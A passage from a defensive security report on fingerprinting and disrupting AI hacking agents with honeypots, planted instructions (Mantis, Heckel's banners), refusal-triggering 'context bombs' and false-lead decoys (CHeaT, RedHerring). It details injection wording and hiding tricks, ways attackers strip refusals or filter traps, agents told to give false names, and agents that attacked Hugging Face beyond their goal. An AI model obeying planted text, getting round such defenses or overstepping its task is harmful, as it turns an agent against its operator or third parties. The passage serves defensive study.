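| False service | Declared name alone | Writing alone | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MCP server | 88% | 45% | 91% |
| Desk for approving changes | 90% | 54% | 92% |
| SSH server | 84% | not tested | not tested |

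When the researchers withheld one harness or one type of task from training, the combined method still identified the right model in 90% to 92% of runs, compared with about 7% for random guessing. The writing therefore helps identify the model, but most of the accuracy comes from agents stating their own names. The results cover few proprietary models because most of the strongest ones refuse to attack systems.

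The researchers did not test the traps on human visitors or scripts. Their figures measure how well the traps identify the model when an agent is already known to be present, which is a different problem from Palisade's. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that browse websites, explicitly assumes that the site's operator has already recognised the visitor as automated. The task is then to identify which agent it is. In one test, the software may also answer "unknown", an option that a defender on the open internet would need.

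### Recognising the harness

The harness has less influence on the writing, so Pasquini and colleagues built another trap to test how the harness runs tools. This trap is disguised as a system for updating a group of machines, and its log contains three fake credentials in different formats.

Some harnesses hide parts of passwords and keys before the model reads them, each by its own rules. Of three types of credential, the open-source harnesses Hermes Agent and OpenClaw shorten different ones, while OpenCode and Anthropic's Claude Code shorten none. An agent that tries to log in with a shortened credential therefore reveals which harness it uses. The trap also delays one reply to measure when the harness times out, and records whether several requests arrive together or one after another.

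The rules identified the right harness among the four in 92% of runs. The researchers wrote them from the harnesses' source code before the test, so they did not fit the rules to the test. In 44% of runs, the evidence was something only the harness could have caused, and the identification was always right. The other identifications relied on weaker clues, such as sending requests one at a time, which a model can also choose to do. Three of the six failures happened in sessions so short that the trap collected almost no evidence.

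### When agents lie about their identity

An operator can tell an agent to give a false name. Pasquini and colleagues did this with six models, using the names of real models outside their panel. The agents gave the false name in 92% of runs, and the accuracy of the declared name fell from 95% to 8%. The combined method fell to 8% too, because it trusted any plausible name. Identification from the writing barely changed, falling from 81% to 77%. (These figures are higher than those in the table partly because this test used only six models and one task.)

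The researchers then changed their rule to accept a declared name only if they had examples of that model's writing. This raised accuracy from 8% to 79%. But the new rule still accepts a false name if the defender has examples of the named model's writing, so an agent running DeepSeek could pass as Grok. Checking whether the writing matches the declared name would be a better defence. The operator in this test also did not try to disguise the writing, for example by having a second model rewrite each answer.

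Other methods give the agent a task chosen to reveal which model it runs on. In *AgentTrace*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026) had agents copy ambiguous strings into a tool, then identified the model from how it repaired the resulting errors. This suits a customer checking which model a service really uses, because the customer can give the agent instructions, which a server under attack usually cannot do.

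Ediga and Chattopadhyay's *Trace* (2026) identifies the family of models behind an attacking agent from the shell commands it types on a honeypot, without needing a special task or form. It does not try to identify the harness. Its main advantage is that ordinary SSH honeypots already record these commands. Pasquini and colleagues report that Trace named the right family in 98% of sessions, compared with 45% to 54% for their own method using writing alone. But Trace chose among only seven models, each from a different family, while Pasquini and colleagues' 15 models included close relatives such as two versions of DeepSeek V4. Trace's training and test sessions also came from the same hacking exercise.

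### Agents on decoys in 2026

The largest attack counts from decoys that imitate AI services don't show how many attackers were AI agents, because any script can attack an AI system. *OllamaDrama* (2026), a paper on one such decoy, cites the earlier HIVE-AI project, which imitated five AI services and recorded 16,682 attack requests from 1,229 addresses in 20 days. The security company Zenity counted nearly 10,000 attack attempts on its own network of fake AI systems. According to Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction*, almost 3,000 of these tried to steal access keys through a flaw in LiteLLM, software that passes requests to AI models. Their uniform structure suggests that they came from automated tools, but those tools were not necessarily AI agents.

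Even a question in plain English may come from a simple script. Stevens (2026), in *How many states are there in the United States?*, repeatedly found that exact question in honeypot logs and concludes that the senders were looking for unprotected language models to use. A working model would answer correctly, so the sender needed only a fixed question and a way to check the reply.

Decoys that imitate a model service can provide much stronger evidence of an agent, because a harness may send them its whole record. Amazon's MadPot received the working memory of ARTEX agents this way. One of Zenity's decoys received a session from Strix, an autonomous penetration-testing tool. Someone had directed Strix at a French shopping website and told it to continue for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission. Repeated retry commands suggested that a person was supervising it. Another decoy received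 a session from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, whose user had built a scanner to find exposed LiteLLM servers.

These agents were using the decoys as models, not breaking into them, so they sent the decoys their operators' instructions, which an SSH honeypot would rarely capture. The sample is also skewed towards people looking for free computing. Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* warns that attackers can turn an overly permissive decoy of this kind against other targets, while an overly restricted one looks fake and its owner learns little from it.

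A visit to some decoys can show that an agent is present without showing that it is attacking anyone. OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap* describes a honeypot that somebody had discovered and advertised as a free model service. The honeypot then received a genuine coding session, including the contents of files and a list of the user's tools.

Some defenders have inferred from an intruder's commands that it was an AI agent. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes an intrusion on 10 May 2026 as the first by an AI agent that Clark's team at the security company Sysdig had captured. The intruder entered through a flaw in marimo, a programming tool, and stole a key to a gateway server. It then opened eight sessions there from six addresses and copied an internal database in under two minutes. Clark does not say whether the machines it attacked were decoys.

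Clark points to several signs that the intruder was an agent. The commands included a note in Chinese meaning "see what else we can do", trimmed and separated their output as if another program had to read it, and reused a password from an earlier reply. The intruder also copied a table called "credential", although nothing on the gateway identified the application behind the database. Clark treats this as a model's educated guess, but the intruder had listed the database's tables eight seconds earlier and may have seen the name there.

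The other signs are more persuasive together. A person might leave the note, and a careful programmer might format the output, but either would probably struggle to adapt to an unfamiliar database so quickly while working from six addresses. The method of entry is weak evidence by itself, since The Hacker News (2026) reports that attackers had already used the same flaw for manual reconnaissance of honeypots.

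Clark also expects defenders to find it harder to recognise attackers by the order of their commands, because an agent composes new commands for each target. That would be a problem for Trace, whose high accuracy comes from a single exercise. Pasquini and colleagues' combined method is less vulnerable, since it still worked on types of task that the software had not seen.

A web honeypot provides weaker evidence. It received 58 requests in 19 minutes from one exit point of Tor, a network that hides users' addresses. According to a summary on daily.dev, the visitor switched between tools, extracted false credentials from hidden comments and changed its approach midway. This behaviour is consistent with an agent, but it is the only reported evidence and comes from a single session.

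Pasquini and colleagues have also put a few of their traps on the internet. One identified a visitor as DeepSeek V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness, although they had tested neither the model nor the harness. A declared name can identify an unfamiliar model, but the defender has no stored writing from that model to check the name against.

### Who sent the agent, and why?

Correctly identifying the model and harness does not identify the attacker, because many people can run the same software. Extortion gangs and Storm-0940 both used ARTEX, for example. A company that supplies a model may be able to trace a request to an account, but in the largest ARTEX campaign that MadPot recorded, the agents accessed their models with stolen keys, so the account holders were victims. The Chinese note in Clark's case is also weak evidence of who the attacker was, since it could reflect the operator's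 language or the model's tendencies.

Identifying the model that is attacking a server does not show who sent it or why. In July 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The security company Elastic lists the attackers as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, which OpenAI was evaluating with weakened refusals. According to SANS ISC's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, the agent was pursuing a narrow goal, and nobody had told it to attack another company to achieve it. A trap that correctly identified GPT-5.6 Sol would have given the same result if a thief had sent the agent, so it could have led Hugging Face to suspect one of OpenAI's customers.

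## Can planted instructions stop or turn an attacking agent?

An agent that obeys a planted instruction to type an invented command reveals itself, but it can still continue the attack. Defenders have also tried to end attacks with planted text. Some of this text is meant to make the agent's model refuse to continue. Other text gives the agent a new task, which may waste its time or open its operator's computer to the defender.

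### Appeals, orders and false exploits

*Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (Heckel, 2024), a Cambridge master's thesis, reports one of the first tests of planted instructions. Heckel ran agents on a network with a vulnerable machine and a honeypot. The planted text was in the honeypot's SSH banner, the line that gives a server's software version, so an agent read it while scanning the network, before it had broken into anything.

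Heckel compared three texts. One told the agent that its behaviour was malicious and asked it to stop. Another ordered it to run a command. The third claimed that the honeypot had a flaw and told the agent where to download an exploit. The exploit was fake and opened the agent's own machine to a remote login. Heckel tried each text three times with each of three models, then repeated the trials after warning the agents that scan results might contain a prompt injection.

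| Planted text | Llama 405B | Mistral Large 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Appeal to stop | 0/3 | 1/3 | 0/3 |
| Appeal to stop, agent warned | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 |
| Direct command | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| Direct command, agent warned | 3/3 | 3/3 | 0/3 |
| False exploit | 1.5/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 |
| False exploit, agent warned | 0/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 |

Three trials are too few to estimate a success rate, since even three successes out of three are compatible with a true rate as low as 37%. But the appeals did so much worse than the commands that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The agents noticed the odd banner and attacked another service. Longer warnings about law and morality also failed, even after Heckel used software to optimise the wording.

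These models had already agreed to hack. Heeding an appeal would have meant reconsidering that decision, whereas a false exploit looked like help with the job. Heckel compares the agents to unskilled hackers who run code from strangers. Llama often avoided the trap by examining the script first, which used up its remaining steps. After being warned, GPT-4o rejected the direct command every time but still ran the false exploit every time.

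### How Mantis works

In *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) turned the idea into an automatic defence called Mantis. It runs alongside the real services on the machine it protects, and it requires no information about which model is attacking or what the machine's real weaknesses are.

Mantis starts with a decoy service that looks easy to break into. One decoy is a file server that accepts anonymous logins. Another is a web login page that appears to pass whatever a visitor types straight to a database, a flaw called SQL injection. The page displays a database error to hint at the flaw. Both weaknesses are common in hacking exercises, which probably appear many times in models' training data. Mantis can also hide a note in the decoy's banner that the service is vulnerable.

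The decoy then waits for the visitor to log in anonymously or exploit the login page. Either action is some evidence that the visitor is hostile, although an anonymous login is weak evidence because some public file servers allow it. The researchers found that agents followed instructions more readily once they had made some progress, so waiting also makes the agent easier to steer.

Mantis puts its instruction in the decoy's next reply, worded as congratulations on nearly succeeding followed by the next step to take. This worked better than telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions. Mantis varies the wording at random and hides the text with formatting codes and web-page comments. A person looking at an ordinary terminal or browser won't see the instruction, but the agent's harness passes the raw reply to the model.

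In the passive mode, the instruction sends the agent to a second file server to look for data it supposedly needs. Whenever the agent opens a folder, the server generates more folders inside it, with names that suggest backups or keys, and repeats the instruction, so the file system has no bottom. In the tests, the agents kept going deeper and never turned back. The server can also list thousands of folders at once, which fills the model's input and raises the operator's bill. The bill rises more if the agent's harness resends recent results in full than if it summarises them or cuts them off.

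In the active mode, the instruction makes the agent compromise its operator's machine by opening a connection from it to the defender and handing over control of a command line. Models often rejected an instruction that openly did this, but they were much more likely to download a file from the decoy and run it without reading it. Mantis then runs a test command to confirm that the connection works, and a person or another program can then take over.

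### What Mantis achieved in 2024

Pasquini and colleagues tested Mantis against the agents AutoPenAgent, HackingBuddyGPT and an automated version of PentestGPT. In the main tests, PentestGPT and AutoPenAgent ran on both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and HackingBuddyGPT ran only on GPT-4o. The targets were three machines that the training site HackTheBox rates "very easy". They ran each combination of agent, model, target, decoy and mode ten times, with up to 30 rounds per run.

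An agent won if it found a secret string on the real machine. Mantis won only if the agent failed to find the string and also fell for the sabotage. In the passive mode, falling for the sabotage meant that the agent stayed in the fake file system until the rounds ran out.

The agents won 134 of 150 runs without Mantis and fewer than 3% with it. The paper gives Mantis's success rate as about 95.4%, although the 450 runs in its main table average slightly under 95%. Most of Mantis's failures involved the fake login page, where agents sometimes got the SQL injection wrong and moved on to another service, which could be the real, vulnerable one.

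The easy targets make this a demanding test in one respect, because an agent that ignored the decoy could often win within six rounds. On two harder machines, the best agent failed every time even without Mantis. With Mantis running, it went for the decoy every time, so those runs are evidence that the decoy attracts agents but not that it prevents break-ins.

The 95% figure applies to agents from 2024, which attacked whichever service looked easiest and had not been prepared for planted instructions. The researchers expected attackers to adapt by filtering out Mantis's stock phrases or isolating the machine that runs the agent. They argued that Mantis would still be useful if it forced attackers to put a person back in charge, which would make attacks slower and more expensive.

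### Context bombs

In July 2026, the security company Tracebit returned to the simpler aim of making the agent stop. It proposed "context bombs", short strings that trigger a model's safety refusals (*Context Bombs*, 2026). Malware developers had already used such strings to stop AI tools from analysing their code. In October, Tracebit (2026) extended the work to traps that delay agents and raise their costs.

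Heckel's appeals had asked agents to stop hacking. Tracebit mostly avoided mentioning hacking, because an agent that has reached a store of secrets has already shown that it will hack. Text about dangerous biology worked on the leading Western models. Chinese-language text about politically sensitive subjects worked on Chinese models hosted by Chinese companies.

The refusal can come from the model or from a filter run by the model's provider. In Tracebit's illustration of an attack, DeepSeek's service returns an error message and the run ends. Such a filter may be hard for an agent to get past, because the string stays in the agent's record and would trigger the filter again at the next step unless the harness removed it.

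A string that causes a refusal by itself often fails in a real attack, where it is a few words among tens of thousands. Tracebit therefore tried many strings on agents doing routine administrative work in a small simulated account, and used the ones that worked in its main test.

The main test took place in an Amazon cloud account with about 300 resources and ten possible attack paths. Each agent started with a low-privilege key and instructions to do as much as it could without destroying anything. Some runs had no decoys, and the others had one decoy secret containing a context bomb. Tracebit scored 152 runs in total.

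| Agents | Outcome | No decoy | Context bomb |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| All five models | Administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| All five models | Administrator access and a lasting foothold | 36% | 1% |
| All five models | At least one attack path | 91% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Administrator access | 93% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | At least one attack path | 90% | 0% |
| GLM 5.2 | Administrator access | 64% | 6% |
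| DeepSeek 4 Pro | At least one attack path | 100% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 | At least one attack path | 80% | 22% |

The figures for individual models measure different outcomes, so they don't give a full ranking. Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* reports that Gemini achieved full compromise (administrator access and a lasting foothold) in 60% of runs without a decoy and in no runs with one. Kimi was the least affected model.

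The bombs were most effective at preventing the worst outcomes. An agent could complete a minor attack path before it found the decoy, but becoming an administrator usually took enough exploration that the agent found the decoy first. Every run that completed an attack path in the account with the decoy also raised an alarm, so the defender would at least have known about the attacks that continued.

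### How much of the drop came from the string?

Tracebit's runs without a context bomb had no decoy at all, so the comparison tested the decoy and the text inside it together. A decoy secret containing harmless text might also have slowed the agents down. A third group of runs with such a decoy would have separated the two effects.

The string itself, rather than the decoy, probably caused most of the effect. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026), Tracebit's announcement of the study, reports that ordinary decoys in the company's previous tests gave defenders about eight minutes' warning while the agent kept working. The subject of the string also had to suit the model, which would be strange if any false secret could stop an attack.

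The results for individual models are less certain than they look. If Tracebit divided the 152 runs evenly, each model had about 15 with a context bomb. An agent with a true success rate of 10% would fail all 15 about 21% of the time, and one with a true success rate of 18% would do so about 5% of the time.

Tracebit also dropped runs that failed for reasons it judged unrelated, such as a model being unavailable or running out of room for its record. This could exaggerate the effect of context bombs, because a run that one stops early is less likely to run out of room. The rule may therefore have removed more failures from the runs without a decoy, making those agents look more successful.

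Tracebit sells decoys and offers context bombs as an option in its product, and it stands to benefit from reporting a large effect. But it has published the strings, so other researchers can repeat the test.

### Models without guardrails

Schneier (2026), in *Prompt Injections for Defense*, objects that a refusal string works only on a model that refuses some requests. He expects more attackers to run models without guardrails on their own computers. Tracebit has not tested such models.

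Attackers may not lose much ability by switching to a model that refuses less. They can download an open-weight model, which its developer has published for anyone to run, and alter it to remove most of its refusals. Even unaltered, open-weight models may refuse less. *Pentest Tests* reports a small personal benchmark by raesene in which the open-weight model GLM-5.2 completed four of six break-in tasks and no content policy blocked it. Claude Opus 4.7 also completed four, but a content policy blocked the other two. The older Claude Opus 4.6 completed all six. Six tasks are thin evidence, but the results suggest that attackers can avoid guardrails without using a weak model.

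The Chinese models' refusals may be especially easy for attackers to avoid. If a provider's filter caused them, an attacker could bypass the filter by running the same model elsewhere. Refusals that the developer trained into the model would remain until someone removed them.

Removing a model's refusals does not train it to distinguish its operator's orders from text on a server, so the instructions that Mantis plants could still work. In Heckel's trials, both downloadable models obeyed the direct command even after a warning, while GPT-4o did not. To be safe from both methods, an attacker needs a model that will hack without refusing and ignore planted orders.

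### Models trained to resist planted orders

Developers now train models to ignore instructions in the material they read. The best public measurements come from a contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In the contest, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate AI agents through material such as emails, files and web pages. The agents ran on 13 models and were doing ordinary work for a user, such as sorting email or fixing code.

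About 3.2% of the attempts succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Coding agents, which are probably the most like hacking agents, followed the planted instructions in 2.5% of attempts, compared with 4.8% for agents using other tools.

These rates are far below Mantis's 95%, but the task was harder. In most scenarios, a participant had to make the agent do something harmful and also hide it from the user in its final answer. A defender doesn't need the agent to hide anything. When only the harmful action is counted, Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed about 16% of the time, and robust models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 obeyed 1% to 3%.

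The planted instructions in the contest also went against what the user wanted, whereas Mantis plants instructions to do something that looks like hacking. Training an assistant not to forward private emails may not teach a hacking agent to reject a promising exploit. In other ways the contest was easier than defending a server, because participants could read the agent's conversation, knew exactly which action they had to cause, and could revise their text after each failure.

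Repetition helps, but less than simple arithmetic suggests. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites figures from Anthropic for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments. They succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If every attempt had an independent chance of 4.7%, the success rate after n attempts would be

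1 − (1 − 0.047)ⁿ,

which is 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The real figure for 100 is much lower, so the model must be much harder to manipulate in some situations than in others. A defender would also rarely get 100 attempts before the attack was over.

A defender who doesn't know which model is attacking should develop the planted text against the most resistant model available. Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded against one model and reran them on others. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One template, telling the agent it is inside a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

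The contest used models from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to manipulate. When the researchers reran the collected attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The 2026 tests of required form fields also suggest this, since every attacking agent that saw the planted instruction recognised it as a prompt injection.

Open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate than the Claude and GPT models. So for now, the models whose refusals attackers can most easily remove also tend to be the most likely to obey a planted instruction. This gives defenders a reason to use both methods, but the advantage will disappear if somebody releases an open-weight model that resists injection as well as the best closed models.

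### Filters in the harness

An attacker can also protect an agent from planted instructions by changing its harness instead of the model. Legitimate security testers were the first to need this protection, because a malicious server can hijack their agents the same way Mantis hijacks a criminal's.

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested planted instructions on CAI, an open-source agent for security testing, and report that all 14 texts succeeded. In the main example, a web page presented a disguised command as evidence of a vulnerability. Within 20 seconds of first contact, the agent had decoded the command and prepared to run it, and the researchers then stopped it. Another text made the agent send its operator's settings, including an access key, to the server. A criminal could collect such keys by running a honeypot for security testers.

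CAI had already labelled the server's output as data, but the agent still followed the instructions in it. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning think the label may have made the text seem more trustworthy. They then built a four-layer filter, which they say stopped every attack, added less than 12 milliseconds of delay and raised false alarms less than 0.1% of the time. But they wrote both the attacks and the filter, so the result is weak evidence that the filter would stop text designed to get past it.

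Prompt injection defences face a much harder test when the opponent adapts. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences with an AI agent that revised its attacks based on the results. Over more than 20,000 attacks, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was ordinary code that checked the model's answers for leaked secrets before anyone saw them. A similar check would be harder to build into an attacker's harness, because the code could look for known secrets, but nobody can list every command that might harm a hacking agent's operator.

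An operator can limit the damage by running the agent on an isolated machine that contains nothing valuable. This weakens Mantis's active mode, since the defender gains control of only that machine. Isolation does not protect the agent against a refusal string or an endless file system.

Another option is to have a second model clean the text before the agent reads it. *PromptArmor* (2025) describes such a filter for general-purpose agents and reports that it held up against attacks designed to get around it. The filter would be harder to use with a hacking agent. Rahul Dev T Y and Nath (2026), in *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents*, point out that guardrails for chatbots are designed for input from trusted sources, whereas a hacking agent takes its input from hostile systems and turns it into commands. Much of what the agent needs to read, such as configuration files and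 instructions for exploits, also looks like orders, so a filter strict enough to catch a well-disguised trap would remove useful information too.

Context bombs are easier to filter because they have nothing to do with the attack. A harness could delete the latest output whenever the model refuses, then continue or switch to another model. One reader of Schneier's blog predicted that attackers would soon add such filters. Tracebit found that a simple encoding of the strings still triggered refusals in about 90% of cases on models that can decode it easily. Encoding would therefore defeat a filter that looks only for the published text, but not a harness that reacts to the refusal itself. Even if the harness recovered, the attacker would already have set off the alarm by reading the decoy.

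### The defender's own agents

A planted string affects any model that reads it, including the defender's. If the bicycle firm's AI assistant checks every stored secret to see which have expired, a context bomb could stop it halfway through. An instruction like those in Mantis's active mode could do more damage, because the assistant might run the defender's code on the firm's own computers.

Tracebit suggests choosing strings that affect models the firm doesn't use. This is easy for a firm that uses only Western models and mainly worries about attackers using Chinese ones, but it doesn't protect the firm from an attacker who uses the same model as its staff. Tracebit also argues that a legitimate agent usually reads one particular secret, while an intruder reads them all. This is plausible for an agent fixing a fault, but not for one doing an audit or a backup, which can require reading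 many secrets. The July study tested only attackers, so it didn't measure how often the strings stop legitimate agents.

Copies of the context bomb may cause more trouble than the original. Security software often records what an intruder has read, and firms increasingly have AI models examine those records. A context bomb copied into the records could stop the model that is supposed to investigate the alarm. A firm can reduce this risk by recording the decoy's name but not its contents.

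Mantis's instructions could also hijack a security tester the firm has hired. The firm could warn its testers about the decoys, but then it would not learn how its defences perform against an attacker who does not know the decoys are there.

### When does defence become hacking back?

The main legal question is whether the defender gains access to somebody else's computer or damages it. Mantis's active mode gains access as soon as it runs its test command. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation, and practically any machine connected to the internet counts as protected. The Act exempts authorised work by law-enforcement and intelligence agencies but has no similar exemption for private victims who fight back.

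Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers anyone who knowingly causes a computer to perform a function in order to gain unauthorised access to programs or data. That wording fits a planted instruction well, since the defender causes the attacker's machine to open the connection. Authorisation has to come from a person entitled to give it, and an operator whose agent was tricked has hardly agreed to let the defender in, though a defender could argue that the agent chose to run the file.

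The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allowed companies to take defensive measures on their own networks, but excluded measures that give unauthorised access to other people's systems or substantially harm them. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, a bill introduced in 2017 and again in 2019, would have given some victims a defence against prosecution for entering an attacker's computer, but neither version became law.

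A refusal string is much easier to defend legally. It stays on the defender's own system, an intruder has to fetch it, and it gives the defender no access to anything. At worst, it usually makes a model decline to answer. A prosecutor could argue that this impairs the availability of a program, which the American law counts as damage, but the model is still working as its developer intended and the operator can restart it.

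A planted sentence telling an agent to delete its operator's files could create the same legal risk as a program that deletes them. The American law covers the transmission of information and commands as well as programs, if the sender intentionally causes damage without authorisation. Heckel proposed that developers could build their models so that certain trigger phrases make an agent stop, partly because a defender could use these phrases without sending any code to the attacker.

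Striking back also raises an ethical problem. Attackers often work through machines they have already broken into, so a counterstrike may hit another victim's computer. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, a counterstrike could have given Hugging Face control of a machine belonging to OpenAI or to someone else. Even the passive mode can hurt bystanders. The ARTEX agents ran on stolen keys, so an endless file system would have run up the bills of the keys' owners.

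## Can false leads exhaust an agent without giving it orders?

Mantis kept agents in its endless file system partly by repeating an instruction in every folder. A false lead is a file name, version number or piece of code that looks worth pursuing, and the agent decides to pursue it without being told to. Training a model to ignore planted orders therefore does little against false leads. An operator also can't tell the agent to distrust everything on a server, because the agent needs real file names, version numbers and code to break in.

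In *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (2025), Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky present CHeaT, a free tool that plants false leads in the ordinary text of a network, such as logs, file names, settings and the hidden comments of web pages. In one experiment, they gave the hacking agent PentestGPT access to a file server with many typical folders. One folder, named as if it held private documents, contained 250 more folders nested one inside another. Over 20 trials, the agent consistently went to the bottom, although it had no instructions to do so. The researchers conclude that hacking agents tend to exhaust one line of search before trying another.

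### Cloak, honey and trap

CHeaT has 15 techniques, grouped into six strategies under three headings. Cloaking hides valuable things from the agent, honey makes the agent reveal itself, and traps stop or delay it. Only one technique requires prompt injection, and 11 depend on plausible falsehoods.

One cloaking technique is to plant a false version number. The defender leaves a log entry suggesting that a server runs an old encryption library with Heartbleed, a famous flaw that leaks memory. The agent tends to try the Heartbleed attack, which can't work, instead of looking for the server's real weaknesses. This exploits a bias in the model's training data, which probably mentions famous flaws far more often than obscure ones.

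The honeytoken example exploits tokenisation, the step that breaks text into the numbered fragments a model processes. Some special characters affect what a model reads but not what a screen shows, and others do the reverse. If a defender puts one in a false password, a person and a model will copy different versions of it, and the login attempt shows which of them copied it. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues compared four models with a person using a text editor, and some of the characters worked consistently on all four models. They did not test scripts, which copy a file byte for byte and could be mistaken for either. The login attempt also can't show whether the model was an attacker's or the firm's own assistant.

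A trap can exploit a model's limited memory by giving it too much to consider. PentestGPT keeps a written list of possible tasks, which its model reads before choosing the next step. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues started with a list containing one obviously valuable task, logging in with verified credentials, then added unimportant tasks involving invented flaws and ports. At first the agent always chose the login, but once the list had about 60 tasks, it did so only about 20% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro also struggled to choose the right task, even though it could take in far more text than the other models.

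Another trap is a loop of three files, each pointing to the next for the password. GPT-4o identified the loop but did not abandon it, and kept going back to check for anything it had missed. After three rounds it began to hallucinate hidden files, and after eight, hidden credentials.

### What the tests of CHeaT measured

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues wrote 249 false texts and put each in 17 places, including web pages, file names and command histories. They showed the resulting 4,233 items to three hacking agents, PentestGPT, AutoAttacker and PenHeal, each running on four models from 2024. They counted a false lead as successful once the agent had added it to its notes. On average, this happened 55% to 68% of the time, depending on the model. These figures mostly measure whether agents accepted the falsehoods, and an agent that accepted one could still break in by another route.

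The researchers also reworded the texts as prompt injections. This helped a few techniques but made most of them less effective, because the model or its provider often detected the manipulation. This is good evidence for the main idea behind CHeaT, because an instruction to ignore previous instructions is easier to recognize as an attack than a false version number that looks like thousands of real ones.

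The best-known claim about CHeaT is that it protected 11 machines with a 100% success rate. The machines came from hacking exercises, and the only attacker was PentestGPT running on GPT-4o. PentestGPT attacked each machine three times without CHeaT and three times with ten false texts in place, and it never found a way in when CHeaT was used.

Without CHeaT, PentestGPT broke into only seven of the 11 machines, so there was nothing to prevent on the other four. On those seven, CHeaT reduced break-ins from 14 of 21 attempts to 0 of 21. This is a large effect, but an agent with a true success rate of 13% would still fail 21 times in a row about 5% of the time. The researchers had also chosen the false texts from the combinations that worked best in their earlier tests, which included the same agent and model. The 100% prevention rate is therefore a strong result against one agent from 2024,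 but it may not hold against others.

### A decoy that is costly to disprove

An agent searching source code for unknown flaws has to decide which suspicions to test. Zhang and colleagues examined 300 searches by Qwen3.8-Flash, an open-weight model. In an average search, it suspected 32 flaws and started testing 24 of them, and it abandoned 63% of the tests it started. Testing took up about 74% of the time, and testing a suspicion took 11 times as long as forming one. (Another copy of the same model sorted the steps into these categories and counted doubtful ones as testing, so the true share could be lower.)

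The RedHerring system adds decoys to the code that look like flaws and take a long time to disprove. Each decoy has two parts. The first is a plausible chain of functions, adapted from a real flaw in other software, that seems to carry an outsider's input to a dangerous operation. The second is a false link, a condition that the input must meet before it can enter the chain. The agent has to work out that no input can meet this condition and that the dangerous operation therefore never runs.

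In one version of the false link, the program calculates a number x from the input and continues only if

x² ≡ A (mod N),

which means that dividing x² by N leaves a remainder of A. The defender makes N by multiplying two secret prime numbers, then chooses an A for which the equation has no solution.

For example, if the primes are 7 and 11, then N is 77, and A could be 6. If x² left a remainder of 6 when divided by 77, it would also leave a remainder of 6 when divided by 7. But dividing a square number by 7 can only leave 0, 1, 2 or 4, so no x works. Anyone who knows the factor 7 can show this in seconds. Factoring 77 is easy, but RedHerring uses primes about 300 digits long, and nobody has a practical way to factor their product. The defender also chooses an A that is impossible for both primes, as 6 is for 7 and 11, because a quick test would expose an A that was impossible for only one.

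The difficulty of factoring doesn't always protect the decoy. Zhang and colleagues give an example for the network-analysis program Wireshark in which x is built by repeating a single 32-bit number, so x has only about 4.3 billion possible values. At a million checks per second, a program could rule out all of them in about 72 minutes without factoring anything. That is still a long time to spend on one false suspicion, but a script written for one decoy might work on others.

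### How decoys use up a budget

Suppose an agent has time for 20 tests, and the code has 10 real flaws that it would suspect. Without decoys, it can test all 10 and find every flaw. If the defender adds 30 decoys that the agent can't distinguish from real flaws, the agent has 40 suspected flaws and can test only half of them, so it finds five real flaws on average.

With B tests, r real flaws and d indistinguishable decoys, the average number of real flaws found is

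r × min(1, B/(r + d)).

If the agent can run 20 tests and there are 10 real flaws, the first 10 decoys would waste its time without hiding any flaws, because it could still test everything. Only decoys beyond those 10 reduce the number of flaws it finds. The attacker can also give the agent more time. With 30 decoys, the agent would need 40 tests instead of 10 to find every flaw, but none would be permanently hidden.

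A quick way to recognise decoys would help the attacker more. If the agent could reject 24 of the 30 decoys without testing them, and rejected no real flaws, it would have 16 suspicions left and could test them all, so it would find all 10 flaws. But an agent that rejects decoys may also reject real flaws. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues measured this trade-off with attackers prepared to spot CHeaT's texts. One attacker, which combined several detection methods by majority vote, rejected 82% of the planted texts and 25% of the harmless ones. Another, whose instructions described the defence, rejected 99% of the planted texts and 94% of the harmless ones. The table applies those rates to the example, although decoy code may be easier or harder to recognise than CHeaT's texts.

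| Rejected without testing | Suspicions left | Real flaws found on average |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 40 | 5 |
| 24 decoys and no real flaws | 16 | 10 |
| 82% of decoys and 25% of real flaws | about 13 | 7.5 |
| 99% of decoys and 94% of real flaws | about 1 | 0.6 |

The majority-vote attacker would discard a quarter of the real flaws but still do better than one that trusted everything. The attacker with the detailed warning would be so suspicious that it would find almost nothing.

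### What RedHerring achieved

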